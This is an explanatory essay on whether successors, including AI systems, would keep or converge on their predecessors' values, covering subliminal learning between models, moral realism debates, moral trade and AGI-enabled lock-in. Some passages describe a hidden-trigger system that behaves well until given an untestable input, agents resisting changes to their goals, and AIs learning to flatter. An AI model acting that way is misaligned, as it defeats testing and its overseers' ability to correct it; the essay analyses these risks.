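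Cloud and colleagues found this when teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when the two had been set up independently. They attribute this to how training adjusts a model's numerical weights. If the student starts with the same weights as the teacher did, learning to imitate the teacher's output on any subject tends to move the student's weights in the same direction the teacher's moved.

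Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. When Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the share of its answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. But the share was only 12.9% when they tested the student without a standard opening instruction, unrelated to wolves, that it had seen during training. The effect disappeared when they retrained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that takes less compute and trains only a small set of added weights. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA.

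Tang and colleagues contradict this. They retrained all the weights of a small model and still found the effect. They also found a much weaker effect between models that started from different weights. The table shows the share of students that came to favour the teacher's animal more than any student in a comparison group did, and the typical rise in that preference among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Typical rise among them |
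|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same design, but different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even these small rises may not be general. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained OLMo and Qwen models on numbers generated by each other and found no transfer in either direction. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for dogs chose dogs 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1% before training.

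These results suggest that machine inheritance works very differently within a lineage than between lineages. A model can pass a preference to its close relatives through text that no human reader would suspect, even when every mention of the preference has been removed. People share no starting weights with any model, so if human values reach machines, they presumably do so through the meaning of what people write and reward, as Hanson assumes. But once models train their own close relatives, they could also pass on quirks that no human wanted.

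A parent model's stated preferences may not predict what its offspring will inherit. In some experiments, Tang and colleagues gave the teacher its preference by training it on documents about the animal. First-person documents gave the teacher a stronger preference than third-person documents did, but the teacher passed less of that preference on.

Most of this evidence concerns small models and their favourite animals, which are far removed from values such as justice or friendship. It may not even concern preferences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies used teachers that liked the animal in question, so a student that names owls may have learned to like them or only to mention them more often. A teacher that hated owls would help to separate the two. If its students also named owls as their favourite more often, they would have inherited the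 teacher's tendency to mention owls but not its dislike of them.

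## Would successors come to agree by reasoning or by living under similar pressures?

Successors might come to share their predecessors' values without inheriting them, either by reasoning or by living under similar pressures. Reasoning could lead them to agree only if there were moral truths that any capable mind could find, much as mathematicians who have never met can prove the same theorem. Similar pressures could do so only if agents facing similar problems arrived at similar values as solutions, much as animals with no winged ancestor in common can evolve wings. If either happened, it would matter much less whether the successor was a human child, an edited upload or a machine trained on another machine's text.

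### Can a very intelligent mind want anything at all?

The argument that successors would come to agree by reasoning depends on four claims: some moral truths hold whatever anyone values, a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them, it would then want to act on them, and this desire would outweigh its other desires. If all four are true, successors will approach the same values as they become more intelligent, whatever values they started with.

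Bostrom (2012) claims in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, because it treats intelligence and goals as separate axes of a graph. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A mind that is extremely good at these things might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

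The thesis is compatible with the first link. Bostrom allows that there may be objective moral facts, and even that anyone who fully understood them would have to act on them. But he denies that intelligence alone is enough to make a mind understand those facts and be motivated to act on them. A brilliant planner might lack some other faculty that moral understanding requires. It might understand the facts but have no motive to act on them, if David Hume was right that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. Or it might have that motive but a stronger desire for something else. Stapledon's Great Brains are a fictional example of understanding without the motive.

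Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather face agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still plan extremely well, for example by scheduling all his surgery for Tuesdays.

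The thesis has a few exceptions, since a very simple mind can't hold complicated goals, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are common. So although it refutes the view that intelligence guarantees good values, most of the minds that actually arise, through evolution or through training on human writing, might still respond to moral reasons.

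### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Sharon Street (2006) addresses the second link, whether minds like ours could find moral truths at all. She argues against realists, who believe that some things are good or bad, right or wrong, independently of any attitude that anyone has or would have after reflection. She asks how such truths could be related to the effects of natural selection on the human mind.

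People in very different cultures think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a favour is a reason to do one in return. Chimpanzees also seem to feel that grooming or shared food calls for help in return. Street imagines the reverse judgements, such as that kindness is a reason to harm the person who showed it, or that altruists deserve punishment. Creatures that consistently made such judgements would have left few descendants. Street concludes that selection has had a tremendous influence on human values. She adds that it probably acted on basic tendencies of feeling, since differences over fully worded moral judgements come mostly from culture or upbringing.

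A realist could reply that selection had nothing to do with moral truth, but then human judgements would match the truth only by luck. A realist could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths. Street thinks this is bad science. Parents who believe they should feed their children will have more surviving children whether or not the belief is true, so its truth adds nothing to the explanation. She avoids the dilemma by giving up realism and holding that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value it.

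If Street is right, successors have no particular reason to converge on the same values. Darwin's bee-people would be as certain that they had a duty to kill their brothers as we are that it is wrong. More reflection might not help, because reflecting means testing some values against others, and selection influenced those too. Humans and bee-people could both become perfectly consistent and well informed and still disagree as much as before.

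Realists have several replies. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts, arguing that the three main objections to it are flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can answer the dilemma whether or not it is true that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If it is true, selection could have led people to believe it by giving them pleasures and pains, without tracking moral truth. Successors that feel pleasure and pain might come to agree in the same way, but those that feel neither would need another way to find out.

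Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, describes a process he calls "realist social selection", which could have guided human evolution toward moral truth. He draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that majority coalitions in early human bands made rules and punished people who broke them. Those who found the rules easy to follow would have done better, so over many generations enforcement could have shaped an inborn conscience. Natural selection has no foresight, but people choose rules for reasons, so if early rule-makers had discovered moral truths by reasoning and enforced them, human instincts could have come to match those truths.

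He doesn't think it happened. In his view, people made rules to protect their independence and shared interests, and moral facts aren't needed to explain why. The proposal also assumes that people could already find moral truths by reasoning, so it explains how moral knowledge could become instinct but not how anyone first got it. Still, the proposal shows that Street's second option is not hopeless, because human evolution was partly shaped by what people were trying to achieve.

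The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that people discover moral truths. His evidence is that different cultures have moved towards liberal values, which he thinks is best explained by those values being correct. Cofnas offers another explanation, that many people adopt liberal values because they benefit from them, and that rich, peaceful societies make it easier to empathise with others. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that a trend towards agreement can't support moral realism without a genuine history of how the agreement came about. Two people who give the same answer in an exam may both have worked it out, or one may have copied the other. Nations have also recently been moving apart on questions of tolerance.

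### What social life requires

Similar pressures might produce agreement even if there are no moral truths to find. In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020), Arik Kershenbaum argues that natural selection should work on other planets much as it does here, so zoologists can predict something about animals nobody has seen. He relies on convergent evolution, in which distantly related lineages evolve similar traits because they face similar problems. Sharks, dolphins and extinct ichthyosaurs all became streamlined because they had to move fast through water. Kershenbaum expects aliens that build advanced technology to be social and cooperative, because kinship and repeated dealings can favour cooperation anywhere.

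Bostrom partly agrees. He would not be surprised if intelligent aliens cared about food, injury and their offspring, or if members of a social species were loyal to their group, resented free-riders and worried about their reputations. But he thinks an artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake, because it need not have evolved. On this view, aliens could be more like us than a machine built by humans.

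In a 1985 essay called "Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?", the philosopher Michael Ruse argued that intelligent social aliens would probably have a sense of right and wrong, since selection favours creatures that help one another, but that its content could depend on how they lived and reproduced. Ruse later imagined people who felt a moral duty to hate their neighbours. He named this morality after John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for much of the 1950s, who hated the Soviets and knew that they hated him. People could still make and keep bargains, because everyone would expect to be hated.

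Ruse's example shows that cooperation can exist without goodwill, and a standard model of reciprocity explains why. Suppose an agent loses c by helping a partner, gains b when the favour is returned, and has a chance w of meeting that partner again. If partners stop helping anyone who fails to return a favour, cooperating leaves the agent better off when w × b is greater than c. If c is 1 and b is 3, the chance of meeting again must be above one in three. The formula works whether an agent counts its gains in children, paper clips or digits of pi, so creatures with nothing else in common could all learn to keep promises.

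Reciprocity is unreliable between unequal parties. If a powerful successor gives up 1 unit to help its predecessor and can never get back more than 0.1, it loses by helping, even if the two are certain to meet again. Social pressure might therefore make successors honest with one another without making them kind to us.

Sometimes these pressures do produce final values. Many humans value loyalty for its own sake and don't usually calculate whether it will benefit them. Bostrom describes how a planning agent might also come to hold such a value. If others can inspect its goals and will deal with it only if they trust it, the agent has reason to make keeping its commitments a final goal. Two very different successors could then come to share honesty as a final value.

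But honesty and reciprocity mostly concern how to treat others while pursuing other goals. An AI that wanted to make as many paper clips as possible could keep every promise and still have that goal. Values that seem to match can also be directed at different beings. An alien that loves its own young shares parental love with us in one sense, but it may want another species' children to inherit the galaxy no more than we do. The 60 human societies that approved of cooperation could likewise disagree about who deserves it.

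Shared instincts also might not produce shared rules. Ruse and the biologist Edward O. Wilson explained the ban on incest as culture reinforcing an inborn aversion to sex with people one grew up with. Cofnas replies that the rule applies to everybody and forbids sex between siblings even if they grew up apart, whereas the aversion concerns only one's own behaviour. He thinks that biology limits morality only loosely. All human societies have enforced a few general rules, such as a ban on indiscriminate violence within the group, but most others depend on what people want and which faction can impose its preferences. If this is true within one species, the rules of different species under similar pressures could probably differ even more.

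### Smart's optimism

In an essay prompted by the death of the astronomer Alexander Zaitsev, the futurist John Smart expects much more agreement. Zaitsev had used a radio telescope to send greetings to nearby stars without consulting many people, because he believed that anyone able to receive them would be more ethical than we are. Smart shares this belief, but thinks there should be wide debate before anyone sends a message.

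Smart thinks the universe, like a living thing, is shaped both by evolution, which is experimental and unpredictable, and by development, which follows predictable stages, as an embryo does. He thinks intelligent life everywhere passes through similar stages and eventually becomes postbiological. He argues that ethics and empathy hold networks of minds together and become stronger as those networks become more complex, and he cites historians and psychologists who find that people have become less violent and more self-restrained. He expects postbiological minds to be more ethical and empathic than any biological creature could be.

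Embryos develop reliably because, over a very long history of reproduction, those that failed left no descendants. For the same explanation to apply to the universe, universes must reproduce and vary, and selection must favour those that produce good minds. Some cosmologists take the idea of reproducing universes seriously, but nobody has observed it. Smart also argues that complex systems become more predictable as they mature, as adults are more predictable than children. But a system can become more predictable without becoming good.

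A reader of the essay objects that culture, not development, explains much of how people turn out, that cruelty may have become subtler instead of rarer, and that civilisations sometimes collapse. Smart replies that the fall of Rome damaged the wider network less than it damaged Rome's own institutions. But a network can treat its own members better while treating outsiders badly, and a predecessor might end up as an outsider. Smart acknowledges that little science exists to prove or disprove his beliefs.

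### How much agreement would be enough?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, asks more exactly whether people would reach "WAM-convergence" if nothing major, such as an early lock-in, stood in the way. Convergence is widespread if it includes most people with power, accurate if they correctly understand what makes the future good, and motivational if they want to bring about whatever is best, even if it turns out not to be what they now favour. Someone who only wants to help the poor, and would carry on after learning that something else was better, does not meet the last condition.

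People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but Forethought considers this weak evidence that their values are converging, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible and someone who wants them to get whatever they prefer will both support a cure for malaria. Once every disease has a cure, the first may want to put everyone into a state of undifferentiated bliss, which the second may see as the end of nearly everything worth preferring.

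Social pressure also makes agreement look deeper than it is. In 1890, after years of pressure from the American government to end polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more. Forethought compares them to walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions. If two paths differ by one degree, the walkers will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but nearly two miles apart after a hundred miles.

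The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. Moral truth would do so if minds could find it and cared about it. Forethought therefore considers what might happen with and without objective moral truths. If they exist, they may seem very strange to most people. People might avoid learning them, as some avoid lectures on how much they should give to charity, or might accept them and do nothing. If there are no such truths, different people are unlikely to agree about every important detail. As Carlsmith noted, even classical utilitarians might disagree about which pleasure is best. They might also disagree about which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently.

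Forethought doubts that humans would converge on the same values while aliens and AIs arrived at different ones. Shared human preferences seem too vague to settle such precise questions, and anything strong enough to settle them, such as a compelling argument or the nature of pleasure, would probably affect other minds too. More likely, either hardly any minds with different preferences would converge, or a fair proportion of humans, aliens and AIs would.

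However, this depends on the essay's assumption that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible, which is related to the fragility claim. If a good future requires only happy people living in varied and peaceful societies, humans might easily agree on it while some machines did not value it at all.

Superintelligent advisers could help people reason better, but people may choose advisers who share their assumptions, as politicians do, or ignore the advice. Getting richer also doesn't seem to make people much more generous. Forethought estimates that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year on their wealth and give away about $50 billion, or roughly 6% of those earnings.

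Some readers are more hopeful about reflection. A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* who has studied motivated reasoning argues that bias weakens as people consider more evidence and arguments. That should reduce disagreements caused by mistakes, but two unbiased people can still want different things. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future*, a reader responding to MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggests that a few people who seek the truth could slowly influence everyone else. Moorhouse answers that this works only if true moral views are also the most persuasive, and that bad ones may spread better.

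*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* questions the earlier assumption that people would find moral truths by reflecting. If people perceive right and wrong through a moral sense, an AI system without that sense could give terrible advice. Moorhouse replies in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he sees no strong reason why AIs couldn't reason morally as humans do. He worries more that AIs will learn to tell people what they want to hear, because a skill is easier to train when there are uncontroversial answers to check against.

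### Could trade replace agreement?

Successors that don't agree might still bargain. Suppose two groups each control 50 of 100 galaxies. One wants a single galaxy where ordinary human life can flourish and has little use for the rest. The other wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy minds. If the first group trades away 49 galaxies, perhaps in return for a promise that nobody will suffer in them, it loses almost nothing, and the second group has 99 galaxies to fill instead of 50.

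Forethought considers bargains like this the most likely way to reach a future close to the best. They could work even if the people with the right values were a small minority. But if both groups value every additional galaxy as much as the first, and want to fill it with different things, any galaxy one group gains is a loss to the other, and they have nothing to trade. The exception is what the essay calls a hybrid good, such as a society that is both blissful and wise. If each group would rate a galaxy of this kind at 80% of its ideal, both could get 80% of what they want, instead of the 50% they would get by splitting the galaxies evenly.

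Similar values don't always make trade easier. Two religious groups that each want to fill the universe with worship of a different god may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. A successor with values very different from ours could therefore be a better trading partner than one that wanted nearly the same things in the same places.

Threats could ruin such an arrangement. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether he gives in or she carries out the threat, he may wish she had never existed. Forethought notes that if suffering counts for more than happiness, or takes fewer resources to produce, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value.

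Concentrated power is another danger. If 1% of people hold the best values, a randomly chosen ruling group of ten has less than a one in ten chance of including any of them, while a group of a thousand almost certainly will. A reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse points out that a small group could also include a large share of such people, so group size doesn't change the average share. But if people with a small share of power can achieve much of the good through trade, the occasional large share doesn't make up for the many cases with none.

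*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that moral trade matters only when a minority of people have the right values and also hold significant power. Similarly, a predecessor can trade with its successor only if it still owns something the successor wants and can't just take. A predecessor that has lost everything can only hope that its successor will agree with it or show mercy.

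MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at about 5–10% of what it could be, leaving aside the possibility of vast suffering. *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* puts the chance of a near-best future at about one in ten, partly because people might let superintelligent AI systems guide them on ethics. Both figures are subjective estimates, and a low one doesn't mean that successors' values would be alien in the strict sense. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse points out that a future worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best possible one could still be far better than the present, with real joy, freedom and discovery. A reader there compares society to a ship and suggests improving it so that it reliably drifts towards better waters, instead of steering for a tiny island it will probably miss.

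## Can values be passed on unchanged?

A predecessor would not need trade or mercy if it could make sure that its successors shared its goals. Most agents have a reason to try. A woman who loves whales would probably refuse a pill that would make her indifferent to them, even though she would feel no grief afterwards, because the whales would lose a protector. Bostrom uses the term "goal-content integrity" for keeping one's final goals unchanged. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. For the same reason, it usually wants successors who share those goals.

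Bostrom thinks keeping one's goals is in a sense even more basic than staying alive. A program that can copy itself exactly need not preserve any particular copy, as long as something with the same goals continues. The argument assumes that agents judge the future by their current goals. An agent that judged each future by the goals it would have at the time might gladly let its goals be changed, even to ones that left it content with anything.

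Bostrom gives four reasons why an agent might change its goals even when it judges the change by its present ones. It may need to reassure partners who can inspect its mind. Others may care what the agent wants, and it may wish to please or frustrate them. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It may also drop a preference that takes too many resources to store. If storing a preference uses 0.01 units of resources, and there is a one in a million chance that it will ever matter, it is worth keeping only if getting that case wrong would lose the agent more than 10,000 units.

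Humans are often more willing to let their values change than this argument suggests. Bostrom mentions someone who decides to have a child and expects to love it for its own sake, although she doesn't particularly like children now. Still, many agents will want successors who share at least their most important values, and they may not be able to ensure this.

### Copying errors

Suppose each generation has a 99.9% chance of copying a set of values without error. The chance that the values are still intact after 1,000 generations is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%.

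A simple remedy is to keep three copies, compare them in every generation, and restore all three to the majority version. If each copy has an error rate of p, the chance that two or more go wrong in the same generation is 3p² − 2p³. When p is one in a thousand, this comes to about 3 in a million. More copies help further:

| Copies | Chance of failure per generation | Intact after 1,000 generations | Intact after 1 million generations |
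|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Practically never |
| 3 | 3 in 1 million | 99.7% | 5% |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 99% |

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that digital minds could protect their values in this way for millions of years or longer. Error-correcting codes protect data much more efficiently than plain repetition. Computers can also correct errors while they calculate, by running each step on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common answer. The number of repetitions needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation with a trillion steps needs about a third more repetitions per step than one with a billion. The hardware that picks the most common answer can fail too, but engineers can design the system so that such a failure rarely affects much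 of the hardware.

Copying this accurate would remove most of the variation that Lewontin's first condition requires, so natural selection would have little to act on. Some variation would remain, because copies with different experiences may behave differently.

The calculation also assumes that the copies go wrong independently. Storing them far apart keeps a single earthquake from damaging them all, but it doesn't protect against a design flaw they share. If one error in a hundred affects every copy at once, such errors occur on average once every 100,000 generations, however many copies there are. The chance that the values are intact after 100,000 generations is then back to 37%.

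Like conformity in human cultures, voting also protects whatever the majority holds, even if most of the copies have adopted the same mistake.

### Trusting a smarter successor

A predecessor may want a successor cleverer than itself. It can't predict everything such a successor will do, because if it could, it would hardly need the successor. It therefore has to trust the successor's reasoning in general.

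In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that passing on values unchanged is hard even for an agent that reasons perfectly. They studied "tiling" agents, which the online reference page *Tiling Agents* describes as agents that build successors and need to know that those successors will keep similar goals. This problem is now known as the Löbian obstacle.

1. An agent acts only if it can prove, in some formal system of logic and arithmetic, that the action serves its goal.
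2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. It doesn't know what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will have a proof for every action.
3. To approve the successor, it must get from "there is a proof that this action serves the goal" to "this action serves the goal". Since it doesn't know which actions will come up, it needs a general principle that whatever the system proves is true.
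4. No consistent system of this kind can prove that principle about itself.

The last step follows from a theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a system can prove, for some statement S, that if S is provable then S is true. Löb showed that the system can then prove S itself. Systems of this strength can express sentences about their own proofs, including a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then S is true". If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable, and S follows from these two results. This argument can be carried out within the system, so the system can prove that if L is provable, S is provable too. Combined with the initial assumption, this proves that if L is provable, then S is true, which is what L means. Since L now has a proof, the system can prove that L is provable, and S follows.

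A formal system that can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" can also prove S, whatever statement S is. If it could prove this conditional for every statement, it could prove that 0 equals 1.

A stronger formal system can prove that a weaker one is sound, so an agent could build a successor that reasons in a slightly weaker system than its own. That successor must then build one that reasons in a still weaker system, so each agent can prove less than the one before it. The chain ends after a finite number of steps, even if the first agent's system has infinitely many weaker ones below it.

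Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical ways around the obstacle. In one, each agent in an endless series trusts the next agent's system, subject to a condition that it can confirm in every case but can't prove in general. The agents no longer get weaker, but the system also proves that standard set theory contains a contradiction, which hardly any mathematician believes. In the other, trust depends on an unknown number that falls by one at every handover. Someone outside the system can see that the number may be arbitrarily large, but the agent can conclude only that its successor is safe if the number is still above zero.

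Others have since weakened the obstacle without removing it. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver describes systems that can verify their own soundness in a restricted sense, by reasoning about what they may assert. He finds self-modification harder than approving another agent's judgement about one action, because an agent that modifies itself must endorse every judgement its successor might ever make. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way, and proposes two that don't. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, instead of exact proof.

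People have always relied on approximate trust when they have children or hire managers, and today's AI systems don't act only on proofs either, so a lack of proof doesn't prevent anyone from making successors. But small doubts add up over many handovers. If each predecessor has a 99% chance of being right about its successor, the chance that all of them are right falls to about 50% after 69 handovers. A majority vote among advisers may not help much, because advisers who reason alike can all be fooled by the same argument.

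### Goals stated in an old picture of the world

Values can fail to carry over even when every copy is perfect and every successor is loyal. In 2011, Peter de Blanc described a problem he called an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains. If the agent's goal refers to things in that model, and the agent switches to a better model, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning.

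A forager who felt a duty to the spirits of her valley would face such a crisis if she came to believe the spirits did not exist. She might decide that she had really cared about the river and the trees, or about her ancestors' customs, or that she had never had the duty at all. Each conclusion would lead her to treat the valley in a different way, and she could call any of them faithful to her old values.

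Even a goal that seems precise can become ambiguous in new circumstances. Suppose a society programs its machine successors to keep as many people alive as possible, and the successors then learn to make uploads. They could run 1,000 copies of the same woman or run ten different people. The first plan is a hundred times better if every copy counts as a person, but the second is ten times better if copies of one person count only once. The people who set the goal never chose between these ways of counting, because both gave the same answer before uploads existed.

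De Blanc looked for a way to translate an agent's goal from its old model of the world into a new one. Roughly, the agent matches each state in the new model with the old states most like it in what the agent would observe and how its actions would change things, then carries over the old values. This works well when one translation is clearly the best. But two translations can fit equally well and assign different values, and the agent may have cared about something other than how states behave. For example, an upload might behave exactly like the woman it was copied from, and some people would still want to know whether it felt anything.

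Bostrom notes that an agent might rewrite its goal in the terms of a new ontology to preserve the goal. An observer might not be able to tell whether the agent had translated its values or changed them, and the agent might not know either.

### How an institution might hold its values fixed

Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as a weak point in his argument that this may be the most important century in history. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* is such a report. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a particular human. It argues that people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years. Such an institution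 would need to preserve information about its values, carry out its intentions, and prevent anyone from disrupting it.

Written records often preserve too little information. We have the Bible, but we can't ask the people who wrote it what they think of a new technology. Forethought suggests storing whole minds, either uploads or AI systems that have spent a long time learning what the founders meant. When a new dilemma arose, the institution could start a fresh copy of a stored mind, unchanged by later experience. To reduce the influence of whoever explained the situation, it could brief several copies in different ways, then have them debate and vote.

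A stored mind partly solves the problem of ontological crises, because it can apply a goal to cases that no written rule covers. But it also has the old picture of the world, so someone must teach it enough of the new one to understand the question. If copies of it still disagree after hearing the same evidence in different orders, the original values may not contain an answer.

Carrying out the founders' intentions requires AI systems that share them, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The report argues that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem. The systems would not have to be smarter than people, and a dominant institution could ban faster or cheaper rivals, so it could use slow and expensive checks. It could also accept some loss at the start. If a single handover to a stable AI system preserves 90% of what the founders value, and each human generation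 preserves 99% of the previous generation's values, the AI system will have preserved more after 11 generations, or less than 300 years.

Such a system would be difficult to test if it were trying to pass. It could behave well until someone gave it the factors of a particular enormous number, which testers couldn't do because they couldn't find the factors either. Forethought suggests supervising systems whenever they receive an input that nobody could have tested, and examining their internal calculations for signs of disloyalty. It expects that an institution willing to pay for this could probably make its systems transparent enough, but says it can't rule out every source of drift. Supervisors copied from the system they supervise might also share its hidden traits, as closely related models sometimes do.

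### What would switch off the usual causes of change?

Institutions with fixed aims have failed many times, but Forethought argues that AGI or a world government could remove the main causes of those failures.

| Cause of change | Example | What would switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between states | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A world government or something equally dominant |
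| Ageing and death | Later leaders of the Soviet Union and China changed course | AI systems that don't age, or medicine that stops ageing |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism spread | Running out of major inventions, or a ruling group too strong for any invention to topple |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or let it happen | Loyal AI systems in the army, the police and the administration |

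The importance of death in this list is uncertain. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession was the greatest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Forethought also cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, since leaders who last until old age may be rare but especially hard to replace with someone similar.

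Rivalry may matter even without war. Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A world government would remove that comparison as well as the threat of invasion, so its values would be more stable but its failures would be harder to notice.

Preventing rebellion might require a lot of surveillance. In 2022, according to Forethought, about $10 an hour would rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain has, or more. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, far more than the average person in the world earns. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade, and even at the slowest rate, the cost would fall to about $2,400 a year after 20 years. Forethought thinks much less surveillance might be enough if the institution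 could keep others from acquiring weapons of mass destruction or escaping into space.

New technology could still bring an institution's values into conflict. Suppose its rulers want to stay in power, to obey the population, and not to interfere with what people believe. If some invention leads people to want different rulers, the current rulers can't do all three.

Forethought thinks it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for trillions of years, barring an encounter with aliens, and puts the chance at 20% or more on a more cautious reading. It is more confident about millions of years on Earth. It is judging what people could do with AGI, and makes no similar claim that they will do it. But it also notes that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state that nobody can leave, it will almost certainly do so eventually. At 0.1% a year, this becomes more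 likely than not after about 700 years. The chance need not stay fixed, though, and people who saw the danger might reduce it.

Values could also become locked in gradually, without a founding moment. A government could first make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to make itself secure for centuries. Its members could become steadily more certain of their values until nobody was likely to change them, without ever voting to make them permanent.

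### The price of standing still

Bostrom worries that controlling how minds change would mean forbidding nearly every experiment, and the same worry applies to preserving values. Forethought offers several ways to control such changes, but the surest supports his point, since it would have an institution that feared drift ban philosophical enquiry, or even halt all technological and social change. The institution's values might then survive even if they were incoherent, because nobody would be allowed to examine them.

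Some values would survive lock-in better than others. A government could ban awkward questions and still have everyone honour a certain god, but it could not preserve open enquiry this way, because the ban would destroy it. Forethought acknowledges in a footnote that some values include opposition to being locked in, or require ways of making decisions that can't stay stable for long. Lock-in would therefore tend to favour dogmatic values, even if most people began with more open ones.

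As an intermediate option, Forethought suggests that an institution could resist all change except from chosen sources, such as voting or moral reflection. This would preserve a way of deciding without fixing the decisions. But the procedure might not last if voters could abolish it, and if the founders prevented that, they would have fixed at least one decision, that voting must continue.

### The case against locking in early

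Vallinder thinks we should be wary of locking in values or institutions soon, partly because people are bad at designing good ones. He argues that humans became dominant mainly because they accumulated small improvements over many generations, and gives the example of European explorers who ran out of food in Australia in 1860. Aboriginal people gave them bread made from a plant called nardoo. The explorers later found the plant and baked their own, but grew weaker and some starved, because nardoo is indigestible and mildly toxic unless prepared by an elaborate method. Aboriginal people had developed that method through generations of trial and error, and the explorers couldn't work it out for themselves.

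By the same reasoning, someone who fixes an institution in place may be preserving a poor one, or removing something useful that nobody knows how to explain. An ideal arrangement may also stop being ideal when circumstances change.

Vallinder also argues that we find at least some values of almost every past age defective or horrifying, and should expect future people to think the same of ours. This argument is weaker than it looks, because each age tends to prefer its own values whether or not they are an improvement. A medieval villager who foresaw our views on religion might have been right, by his own values, to prevent them. The argument gives a predecessor reason to wait only if the predecessor expects later changes to be improvements that it would accept after thinking them through.

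The lesson of the nardoo is mainly about means, so it doesn't depend on that expectation. Even someone completely certain of her final values should want people to keep testing better ways to achieve them. She might also discover that she had misunderstood what she valued, much as the explorers misunderstood the bread.

Like the philosopher William MacAskill, Vallinder favours a society in which different arrangements can compete, rather than one with fixed values. MacAskill's suggestions include free speech, fairly free migration so that people can leave places they dislike, and international rules that stop any country from dominating the rest. Europe's history offers some support, since thinkers persecuted in one state could often move to another. Vallinder worries that even a democratic world government might leave too little room for such competition. He notes that in early 2020 no country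 allowed trials that deliberately infected volunteers to test Covid vaccines, which suggests that the world's decision-makers may already think too much alike.

But competition favours whichever values spread most easily, and Vallinder accepts that someone would have to set up the competition so that better values have the advantage. He would lock in only features that prevent worse lock-in and help people find improvements. That still requires a lasting power to enforce the rules, because a society that keeps its options open can lose them to a neighbour that doesn't.

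## How far could divergence go over cosmic time and distance?

A power that enforced rules like these on Earth could hear of a breach within seconds. But the Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years wide and no known signal travels faster than light, so a message from one edge to the other and its reply would take about 200,000 years.

How far values diverge depends on how many generations pass during the wait. The table gives that number for people, at 25 years per generation, and for successors who replace or redesign themselves once a year.

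| Message and reply between | Wait | Human generations | One-year generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth and Mars | 6 to 45 minutes | None | None |
| Earth and the nearby star Epsilon Eridani | 21 years | Less than 1 | 21 |
| Opposite edges of the Milky Way | 200,000 years | 8,000 | 200,000 |
| The Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy | 5 million years | 200,000 | 5 million |

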